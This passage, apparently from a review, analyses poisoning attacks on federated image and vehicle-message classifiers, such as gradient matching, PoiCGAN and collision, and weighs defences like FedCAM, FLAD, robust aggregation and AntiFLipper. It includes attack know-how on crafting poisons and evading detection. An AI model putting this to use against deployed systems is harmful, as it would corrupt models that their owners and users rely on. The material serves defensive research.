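1 − cos(∇loss(v, "cat"), Σᵢ ∇loss(xᵢ, "cat"))

Gradient matching is designed so that ordinary training on the poisons also lowers the loss on the victim image with the false label. It matches only the direction of the gradients because their lengths vary greatly during training. By the paper's count, a MetaPoison attack takes as much computing as 8,893 training passes, while gradient matching takes about as much as one. The paper also reports success on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, after altering 0.1% of the images by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel.

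Gradient matching and collision are closely related at the output layer. In the two-class example, a single poison labelled "cat" can match the mislabelled dog's gradient in that layer only if its feature vector points in the same direction as the dog's. With several poisons, only a weighted sum of their feature vectors has to point in that direction, which is close to what Bullseye Polytope requires. The main difference is that gradient matching also covers the earlier layers, where colliding examples differ from relabelled ones. A perfect match would give the server the gradient of a relabelled dog in every layer, so gradient matching imitates a label flip more completely than collision does.

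In *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues applied this method to federated learning for networks of small connected devices. They trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID data spread over ten clients, one of them malicious. The server drew five clients per round. The malicious client started poisoning once the global model had nearly converged. To keep its model from standing out, the client also minimised the distance between it and the global model. The need for this second objective fits the distinction between the two latent spaces, since matching the gradients doesn't make the update look like an honest client's.

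They report that the attack succeeded for all ten victim images they tried, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points from 95%. The attack took longer with less poisoned data, from 100 rounds at the largest share to 800 rounds when the client poisoned 1%. For comparison, they ran the original collision attack, which succeeded 33% of the time at the largest share and 2% at the three smaller ones. This comparison is the only test of feature collision itself in the federated studies described here.

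The comparison fits what one would expect from a changing extractor, but the paper's figures are unreliable. Ten trials can't produce a success rate of 33% or 2%, so those numbers must come from a different count or measure something else, perhaps the model's confidence. Several entries for the number of local passes are strings such as "1111111". The table meant to show that the attack gets past robust aggregation largely repeats numbers from the previous table, in the wrong columns.

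The evidence that the poisons look normal is also doubtful. The paper reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio above 60 decibels, which means that pixels typically change by about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. That is far below the 16 levels allowed in the CIFAR-10 tests, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's structural similarity score of only 0.93, where identical images score 1. The experiment suggests that clean-label gradient matching can work in a small federation with IID data, but its success rates and its comparison with collision need to be replicated.

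### PoiCGAN: generated images with false labels

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) changes images and labels together. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, draws an image for a requested label, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell real image-label pairs from generated ones. Normally, the generator learns to draw cats for the label "cat". PoiCGAN also trains the discriminator to accept real pictures of dogs labelled "cat", so the generator learns to draw dogs for that label. The malicious clients then train on these generated pictures, labelled "cat".

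This method is not clean-label poisoning, because a person who recognised the dog would see that the label was wrong. It is not feature collision either, because it has no term that brings an image's features closer to those of another class. To the extent that a generated picture has a dog's features, it produces the same output-layer gradient as an ordinary label flip.

The tests used three industrial datasets, of faults on power lines, defects in steel and surface textures. There were 20 clients, 40% of them malicious, and the server drew ten per round. From round 50 to round 200, malicious clients trained only on poisoned images. On average, the global model assigned 83.97% of source-class images to the target class, between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points more than under three earlier attacks. (The abstract presents 83.97% as the margin over those attacks, but the results section makes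 clear that it is the success rate itself.)

The individual rates in the paper look like fractions of 20 or 23, so each may come from only about 20 test images. The average would then have a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough for the larger margins to be convincing, but the smallest margin is less certain.

Average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.1%, a drop that any provider that tests its model should notice. Liu and colleagues present it as a small loss that helps the attack escape performance checks, and it is much smaller than the average drop of over 20 points under the other attacks. With only four to six classes, an attack on one of them affects overall accuracy much more than in CIFAR-10, which has ten.

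As evidence of stealth, the PoiCGAN paper compresses whole local models to two dimensions with PCA and measures the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On the power-line data, the distance under PoiCGAN was less than a fifth of the distance under any of the earlier attacks. The paper also reports that PoiCGAN remained more effective than those attacks against several defences.

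A short distance between averages doesn't make two groups indistinguishable. Groups 1 unit apart and 0.1 units wide are easier to separate than groups 5 units apart and 10 units wide. Liu and colleagues' measure ignores width, and they describe the honest and malicious models as two distinct clusters. The comparison may also have favoured PoiCGAN. If malicious clients in the ordinary label flipping runs also trained only on relabelled images, all their data had the same label. Tolpegin and colleagues' malicious clients kept their other images, which would make their updates less unusual.

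Liu and colleagues attribute PoiCGAN's stealth to changing features and labels together, which they think makes the model treat poisoned images much like clean ones from the target class. Another of their results suggests a different explanation for the attack's strength. As the generator trained for longer, the attack became more successful, then less. They attribute the decline to the generated images becoming so similar to real source-class images that the attack amounted to label flipping and conflicted with the honest clients' labels. This agrees with the rule for f. An imperfect image of a dog has features that few honest clients' images share, so their training counteracts its false label less, but those features must still be close enough to a real dog's to affect how the model classifies dogs.

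### Vehicle messages

In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied cars that broadcast their position and speed to each other. The cars jointly train a small neural network to recognise falsified messages, averaging their models with those of nearby cars instead of using a central server. The attacker takes 10% of the genuine messages on each compromised car and replaces the most informative inputs with extreme values typical of falsified messages. The messages are still labelled "genuine", so the model learns to accept such values.

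Sagduyu and colleagues call this a feature-space attack, but by features they mean the inputs themselves, such as speed, rather than the activations φ(x) inside the network. The attacker doesn't search for a message whose φ(x) matches that of a particular victim, so this isn't feature collision in the strict sense. The method is also closer to a backdoor than the term "clean-label" suggests. To measure success, the researchers overwrote the same inputs in falsified test messages. The fixed set of extreme values that the attacker adds at both training and test time works much like a trigger, although they describe the attack as working without a learned one.

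Attack success increased with the number of compromised cars, while accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed. The paper presents these results only as curves. Its defence runs on each car before training. It looks for messages labelled "genuine" that resemble falsified ones, relabels the most suspicious and discards some of the rest. This kept attack success low in the tests. Such a defence can help when an attacker has tampered with a car's data but not its software, as when an outsider poisons an honest client's data. An attacker who controls the software could switch the defence off.

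### Federations with a frozen extractor

Collision should work best in federated transfer learning, because every client has the exact feature extractor and it never changes. The server trains the extractor on public data and freezes it, and the clients train only the layers above. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack in this setting, but the attack uses a trigger instead of a collision. The attacker finds the part of an image that matters most to the extractor and covers it with a pattern whose gradient resembles that of real images of the target class.

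With three malicious clients among ten, the new attack made the model give the attacker's answer for 72% to 91% of triggered images, depending on the dataset. Ordinary triggers, which the frozen extractor had never learned to recognise, worked for at most 19%. With one malicious client among 100, the new attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset.

Arazzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack hardly depends on the number of malicious clients. The same finding also raises the question of how much the poisoning contributes. If a pattern gives a picture of a dog the features of a cat, an unpoisoned model may also classify it as a cat. The main results include no success rate for an unpoisoned model, so they can't separate the effect of altering the test image from the effect of poisoning the training.

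In the two-feature example, this attack moves a dog from (2, 1) towards (1, 2) and labels it "cat". If the dog reaches (1, 2), its output-layer gradient is exactly that of a correctly labelled cat. The altered image then produces a benign-looking gradient, but training on it changes the output layer only as a real cat would. Collision instead moves a cat, still labelled "cat", to the dog's position so that an unaltered photograph of the dog is misclassified, and this produces the same gradient as a label flip.

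## Defences that compare latent features or change the averaging

A colliding image and a relabelled one produce the same output-layer gradient, so a server that clusters these gradients should detect both about equally well. Other defences use different evidence, such as the features each client's model computes for test images, the model's accuracy, or how far an update lies from the rest. Some of these defences respond differently to a collision than to a false label.

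### Running test images through every client's model

A server that receives individual updates can rebuild each client's trained model by adding its update to the global model. It can then run its own images through these models and compare the feature vectors. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *FLARE* because defences that examine only the model's parameters had limited success against carefully crafted updates. According to *PenTiDef* (2026), FLARE uses the feature vectors for an auxiliary dataset to give each client a trust score, then filters out models with low scores. Wang and colleagues report that it works against untargeted attacks and two kinds of backdoor.

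*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) describes a related system, GeminiGuard, designed for non-IID data:

1. The server first discards updates whose weights look suspicious.
2. It runs a set of examples through each remaining model and records the activations in several layers.
3. It measures how much every two clients' activations differ, and averages each client's differences from all the others.
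4. It gives clients with a large average difference a low trust score, and uses the scores as weights in the average.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its simplest form is the distance between two averages. Suppose the server has one photograph of a dog and one of a cat. Two honest models give the dog the features (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9), and the cat (1, 2) and (1, 2.1). A malicious model, trained on dogs labelled "cat", gives the dog (1.4, 1.6) and the cat (1, 2). When each model's features are averaged over the two photographs, the honest models' averages are 0.05 apart, while the malicious model's average is 0.42 from one and 0.46 from the other. The malicious model's mean distance from the other two is therefore 0.44, compared with 0.24 and 0.26 for the honest models.

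This works if most clients are honest and their models produce similar features for the test images. An honest client with no dog images may also shift the features of dogs, since its training does nothing to preserve them.

FedCC does without test images. According to *PenTiDef*, it compares the last feature layer of each client's model with that of the global model, and then divides the clients into groups with k-means. Since it uses no auxiliary data, it presumably compares the layer's weights. Its measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes two tables of numbers X and Y, after subtracting the mean of each column:

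CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. For tables with one column, CKA is the squared correlation. If one model gives two dogs and two cats the values 1, 1, −1, −1 and another gives them 1, 0, −1, 0, the CKA is 0.5. If the second model gives them −1, −1, 1, 1, the CKA is 1, although the values for dogs and cats are swapped. Ignoring such reflections is useful for comparing networks that started from different random values, because their features have no common orientation. Clients in a federated round all start from the same model, so ignoring reflections only discards information. *PenTiDef* also warns that these representations may be unstable when data are non-IID.

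### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and then restore it. It restores inputs less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large error suggests an anomaly. For example, an autoencoder trained on points whose two coordinates are equal could compress each point to the average of its coordinates. It would restore (3, 3) perfectly but turn (3, 1) into (2, 2), a squared error of 2.

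*FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier detectors that apply autoencoders to the updates themselves. One must be trained on normal updates, which are hard to guarantee. Another, FedGuard, has each client train a small image generator, which the server uses to make test images. The server then doesn't have to collect data, but this adds a lot of communication, and the generated images could reveal clients' private images. A malicious client's generator could also produce mislabelled images, such as dogs labelled "cat".

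FedCAM applies the autoencoder to activations instead:

1. Before federated training begins, the server trains a model on a secret set of 100 labelled images and saves a copy after each pass.
2. It runs the images through all the copies, records the activations just before the output layer, and trains an autoencoder on them. The autoencoder also receives each image's label.
3. In every round, the server runs the same images through each client's model and subtracts a robust average of all the clients' activations.
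4. It discards every client whose reconstruction error is above the round's mean error, and takes the plain average of the rest.

Comparing the features of images that share a label should help against label flipping. If a malicious model gives an image of a dog the features of a cat, those features are unusual for an image labelled "dog", even though they would be normal for a cat.

The threshold is less convincing because FedCAM discards clients whose errors are above the mean. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one client is discarded, even when all are honest. One client with an extreme error can also raise the mean enough to keep another outlier in. With errors of 1, 1.2, 3 and 30, the mean is 8.8, so the client with an error of 3 stays in.

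Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM on handwritten digits, with IID data spread over 1,000 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients added a white square to 8s and labelled them "3". With 10% or 30% malicious clients, FedCAM stopped the backdoor as soon as training began, and overall accuracy stayed close to the level without an attack. The paper doesn't include tests on label flipping without a trigger or on non-IID data.

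### Compressing the updates

A server can also compress each update into a latent space and look for outliers there. In *Defending against targeted poisoning attacks in federated learning*, Gürsoy and Erbil (2022) compress only the parameters that best indicate an attack. This should suit label flipping, which shows up mainly in a small part of the update.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FLAD*, train neural networks to do the compressing:

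1. The server trains copies of the global model on batches from a small clean dataset, which gives it a few honest reference updates.
2. For each of two or three chosen layers, it trains a small network that turns the layer's parameters into one number. The goal is an output of 1 for every reference.
3. It feeds each client's parameters through these networks, so that each client becomes a point with two or three coordinates.
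4. A clustering method called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together. The spread of the reference points determines how close they have to be.
5. The server keeps the group that most resembles the references and averages its updates.

If the references score between 0.97 and 1.02 on one layer, a client that scores 1.01 would join the main group, and one that scores 0.80 probably wouldn't.

The clean dataset contained only 200 to 500 examples, enough for about three to five references, so the estimate of normal variation is rough. The networks also never train on malicious updates, so a network that output 1 for every input would meet the training goal perfectly but detect nothing. The method therefore relies on short training to keep the networks sensitive to unusual updates.

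In tests on handwritten digits with non-IID data and 20% malicious clients, FLAD kept accuracy between 94.5% and 95.2% under eight attacks, compared with 95.2% without an attack. With IID data, it flagged every malicious client in six attacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest clients on average. When Tang and colleagues clustered the updates without compressing them, they classified only a third of clients correctly.

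Tang and colleagues list label flipping as a common attack but don't report a test of it. The closest attack they test is a backdoor with false labels, for which malicious clients apparently altered 80% of their images, whereas a client that relabels only its dog images might alter a tenth.

FLAD was also tested against an attacker who knows its networks and writes updates to get past them. Accuracy stayed near its normal level even with 70% malicious clients. The proposed explanation is that an update similar enough to pass is too similar to an honest one to do much harm. This is plausible for overall accuracy, which was the attack's target. It is less reassuring for attacks on a single class, because in ResNet18 the output weights for dog and cat are only about 0.01% of the parameters.

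### Which of these methods could notice a collision

If the clients train only the output layer, every client's model gives a test image the same feature vector, whatever labels the client trained on, so FLARE and FedCAM have no differences to detect. They would miss an ordinary label flip as well as a feature collision. Collision also works best when the feature extractor is frozen.

If the feature extractor is trained too, collision is harder to notice than relabelling. In the earlier three-pixel example, a training step on the colliding cat moved the dog's features only a fifth as far as a step on the relabelled dog, so a server that used this dog as a test image would get a much weaker signal. In practice the server is unlikely to have the victim image, and a few poisoned images aimed at one photograph should change the features of other dogs even less.

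The output layer is one of the layers FLAD compresses. A collision and a label flip produce identical output layers after a single training step from the same global model, so FLAD computes the same number for that layer in both cases. Its numbers for earlier layers would differ, but the tests included neither attack.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation changes how the server combines the updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, describe three standard rules:

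- Krum uses a single client's update, the one closest to the others. In the original version, the server assumes that m of the n clients are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others, and picks the update with the lowest total.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

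All three treat unusual values as suspect. Zhang and colleagues warn that such rules may exclude many clients and make the global model less representative.

In a small example with non-IID data, seven clients report a change to a parameter that raises the dog score. Four honest clients have no dog examples and report −0.12, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.08. Two honest clients have many dog examples and report +0.6 and +0.8. One malicious client has relabelled its dog examples and reports −0.2.

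| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six honest clients | +0.17 | 0 |
| Plain average of all seven | +0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | +0.04 | 0.13 |
| Median | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| Krum, assuming one malicious client | −0.12 | 0.29 |

The malicious client reduces the plain average by about a third. The median and Krum give a value of the opposite sign, because they ignore both clients that have correctly labelled dogs. This can happen even without an attacker, since the median of the six honest values alone is −0.09.

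In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in a full experiment. Five of 20 clients relabelled handwritten 5s as 8s. In the non-IID runs, 90% of each client's data came from a few classes. One of the defences compared was FLTrust, in which the server trains on its own small, clean dataset. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the server's, and rescales all updates to the same length. The next table gives the accuracy on three digits.

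| Rule | 5s, IID | 5s, non-IID | 8s, non-IID | 9s, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 60% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 57% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 53% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

With IID data, accuracy on 5s stayed close to 60%, about what plain averaging reached without an attack. With non-IID data, the attack succeeded almost completely, and three of the rules also failed to recognise 9s, even though the attack hadn't relabelled them. Li and colleagues didn't run plain averaging on the non-IID data, so their results don't show whether the robust rules were better or worse than no defence.

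FLTrust lowers the weight of malicious clients without necessarily excluding them. In this experiment, the five attackers still had 10% of the weight after 100 rounds with non-IID data. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on their ten clients with sketches, and every client had a positive trust score in every round. In the run where half the clients were malicious but only 21% of circles had false labels, the malicious clients' average score was 0.285. Honest clients' averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.43 across the runs, so the attackers' share of the weight fell only from 50% to a little over 40%. Most of the attackers' data was clean, and their updates mostly pointed in the right direction.

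### When the plain average is the better choice

Peng and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, proving that plain averaging can limit the damage from label poisoning better than robust rules, provided the honest clients' data differ enough. Their 2024 conference paper covered clients that use all their data at each step. The extended version covers clients that train on randomly chosen examples at each step, and momentum, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones.

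The argument uses three quantities:

- δ is the share of clients that are malicious.
- ξ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average.
- A is the largest distance between any malicious client's gradient and the honest average.

The plain average of all clients' gradients differs from the honest average by

δ · (average malicious gradient − average honest gradient)

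which is at most δA in length. An attacker who writes its own update can make A as large as it likes, so plain averaging offers no protection. An attacker who only changes labels can't, because no output-layer coefficient can exceed 1 in size.

A robust rule guarantees an error of at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues prove that ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. The server can't distinguish an unusual honest client from a malicious one, so the possible error grows with the differences among honest clients, even if the malicious ones hardly stand out.

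In the example with seven clients, ξ is 0.63 and A is 0.37, so plain averaging is off by 0.37 / 7 ≈ 0.05. If the six honest clients had held similar data and all reported +0.17, the median would have been exactly right and the plain average would still have been off by about 0.05.

In the theorems, the remaining error is the squared gradient of the honest clients' joint loss, averaged over training. After long training, this error is of order δ²A² for plain averaging and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule. When A and ξ are of similar size, the bounds are of order δ²ξ² for plain averaging and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean's bound is then about 1.6 times that of plain averaging with 10% malicious clients, and 25 times with 40%. Peng and colleagues also show that, when A and ξ are of similar size, no rule that ignores clients' identities can guarantee an error of lower order than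 plain averaging.

The proof that A and ξ are of similar size makes demanding assumptions about the data. It assumes that each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client holds, and that the features of honest and malicious clients have similar lengths. In one set of experiments, Peng and colleagues varied how unevenly they split the digits among ten clients, one of them malicious. The plain average was best at every flipping rate under the most uneven split, and at all but the highest rate under the second most uneven. A typical client in these two splits has little more than one or two classes.

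With IID data and softmax regression, plain averaging was clearly the worst rule. With mildly non-IID data, the best rules were LFighter and FABA, which removes updates far from the average. With one class per client, plain averaging performed best for every type of model, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

In that last setting, none of the rules reached the accuracy of training without an attack. Each of the ten clients held one class, and one client was malicious. When that client relabelled all its data, f was 100% for its class, and no way of averaging could restore the correct labels because no client supplied them. The theorem also concerns the honest clients' overall loss, so the error by that measure can be small even when recall for one rare class is poor.

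Rahman and colleagues also included robust rules in their comparison of detectors, in which 40% of clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best.

| Rule | Digits, IID | Digits, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51.9% | 54.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median | 96.1% | 95.7% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
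| Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 95.6% | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 96.7% | 32.9% | 44.1% |

The median and trimmed mean were far better than plain averaging here, so Peng and colleagues' result isn't a reason to drop robust aggregation rules whenever data are non-IID. Multi-Krum did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10. It measures distance over all of ResNet18's parameters, and a label flip barely changes that distance, so it may have kept many malicious clients.

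Attackers who write their own updates can tailor them to the server's aggregation rule. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks designed to get past outlier checks such as the median.

The bound on A also covers feature collisions at the output layer, because they produce the same gradient there as a label flip. The result is especially useful under secure aggregation, which still allows plain averaging.

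### Scoring clients on a clean test set

Li and colleagues propose measuring each client's effect on every class separately. In their method, Honest Score, the evidence comes from a clean dataset on the server, with equal numbers of each class. It was 5% as large as the training data, or about 3,000 images for handwritten digits. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It measures every client's model on each class.
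2. It measures the global model on each class, and sets the class's risk to 1 minus the accuracy.
3. It multiplies each client's accuracy on a class by the risk of that class, and adds up the products. The total is the client's honest score.
4. It averages the updates with the highest scores and discards the rest.

The paper's example has three classes, with risks of 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. One client has accuracies of 71%, 82% and 65%, and another has 41%, 80% and 97%. Both average 73%, but the first scores 1.19 and the second 1.09. The second client is more likely to be the attacker because it does badly on the class that the global model also gets wrong.

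In the non-IID experiment where the other rules failed on 5s, Honest Score kept 66% accuracy on 5s and at least 83% on every other digit. On clothing images, accuracy on the attacked class was between 71% and 78% when 15%, 25% or 35% of clients were malicious. Li and colleagues call the clothing test adaptive, but only the number of attackers changes, and the attackers don't respond to the defence.

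The server needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious, since that determines how many to discard. If there are none, it discards honest ones. The method also assumes that clients hold similarly varied data. An honest client with no dogs in its data may train a model that becomes worse at recognising them. If dogs are already a high-risk class, that client's score drops, and the global model loses whatever else it could have learned from the client's data.

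A client that altered all its cat images so that their features collide with those of dogs would train a model that misclassifies ordinary dog images, so the client's honest score should fall, as it would after a label flip. But a collision aimed at a single photograph should leave accuracy on the server's dog images almost unchanged, so the client would pass.

### Accuracy reports from the clients

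AntiFLipper, Rahman and colleagues' method, doesn't need test data on the server because it uses the accuracy that each client reports. If a share p of clients is malicious and they report accuracies g lower than honest clients do, a malicious client's reported accuracy is (1 − p) · g below the average for all clients.

The penalty is 0.1 times the square of that difference. With 20 clients, each starts with a trust of 0.05. If 40% of clients are malicious and their label swaps lower reported accuracy by 60 points, each malicious client is 0.36 below average and loses about 0.013 of its trust per round, so its trust would run out in about four rounds. A one-way flip from dog to cat would lower reported accuracy by only about 4.9 points, as calculated earlier. Each malicious client would then lose about 0.00009 per round and, ignoring the rescaling of trust after each round, would take almost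 600 rounds to run out, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments lasted 100 rounds.

The signal can also reverse once the attack has largely succeeded. Suppose the global model calls 60% of dogs "cat" and only 30% "dog". If dogs are a tenth of every client's images, malicious clients report accuracy 3 percentage points higher than honest ones, and the server rewards them. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on honest updates dominating the global model.

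This check counts colliding images as errors even though their labels are correct. Suppose cats make up a tenth of a client's images, and the model recognises 69% of them. If the client alters all the cat images so that the model recognises only 20%, reported accuracy falls by 4.9 points, the same drop as from relabelling all the dogs. A single poisoned image has almost no effect, and none once the global model has learned to classify it as a cat.

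The check adds about 11% to a client's computation when it uses all the local data, or about 1% when it uses a tenth of it. Combining the updates on the server took no longer than plain averaging, while the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum took about 13 times as long on CIFAR-10. Rahman and colleagues also tried attacks that started halfway through training or occurred only every 15th round, and CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed above 70%. They didn't test attackers who flip few enough labels to stay near the average, or clients that falsify their reports.

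AntiFLipper could probably work with secure aggregation, although Rahman and colleagues don't test this. The server calculates trust from the reports alone. The server could send each client a weight, and the protected software could multiply the client's update by that weight before masking it.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | What it needs | Extra cost | Secure aggregation | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence |
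|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing activations, as in FedCAM | Individual models and about 100 labelled images | Running the images through every model | No | Not in FedCAM's tests |
| FLAD | Individual updates and 200 to 500 clean examples | 0.7 to 1.7 seconds of server training per round on images | Not in its basic form, but Tang and colleagues also describe an encrypted version | Yes, for attacks on overall accuracy |
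| Krum, median, trimmed mean | Individual updates and, except for the median, an estimate of the number of attackers | About 13 times the averaging time on CIFAR-10 | Not in their basic form | Yes, with updates written to get past them |
| Plain average | Only the sum of the updates, but very uneven data if it is to beat the robust rules | None | Yes | The bound covers any choice of false labels |
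| Honest Score | Individual models, a clean test set and an estimate of the number of attackers | Running the test set through every model | No | No |
| AntiFLipper | Protected software on every client | 1% to 11% more computation for clients | Probably, with changes | No |
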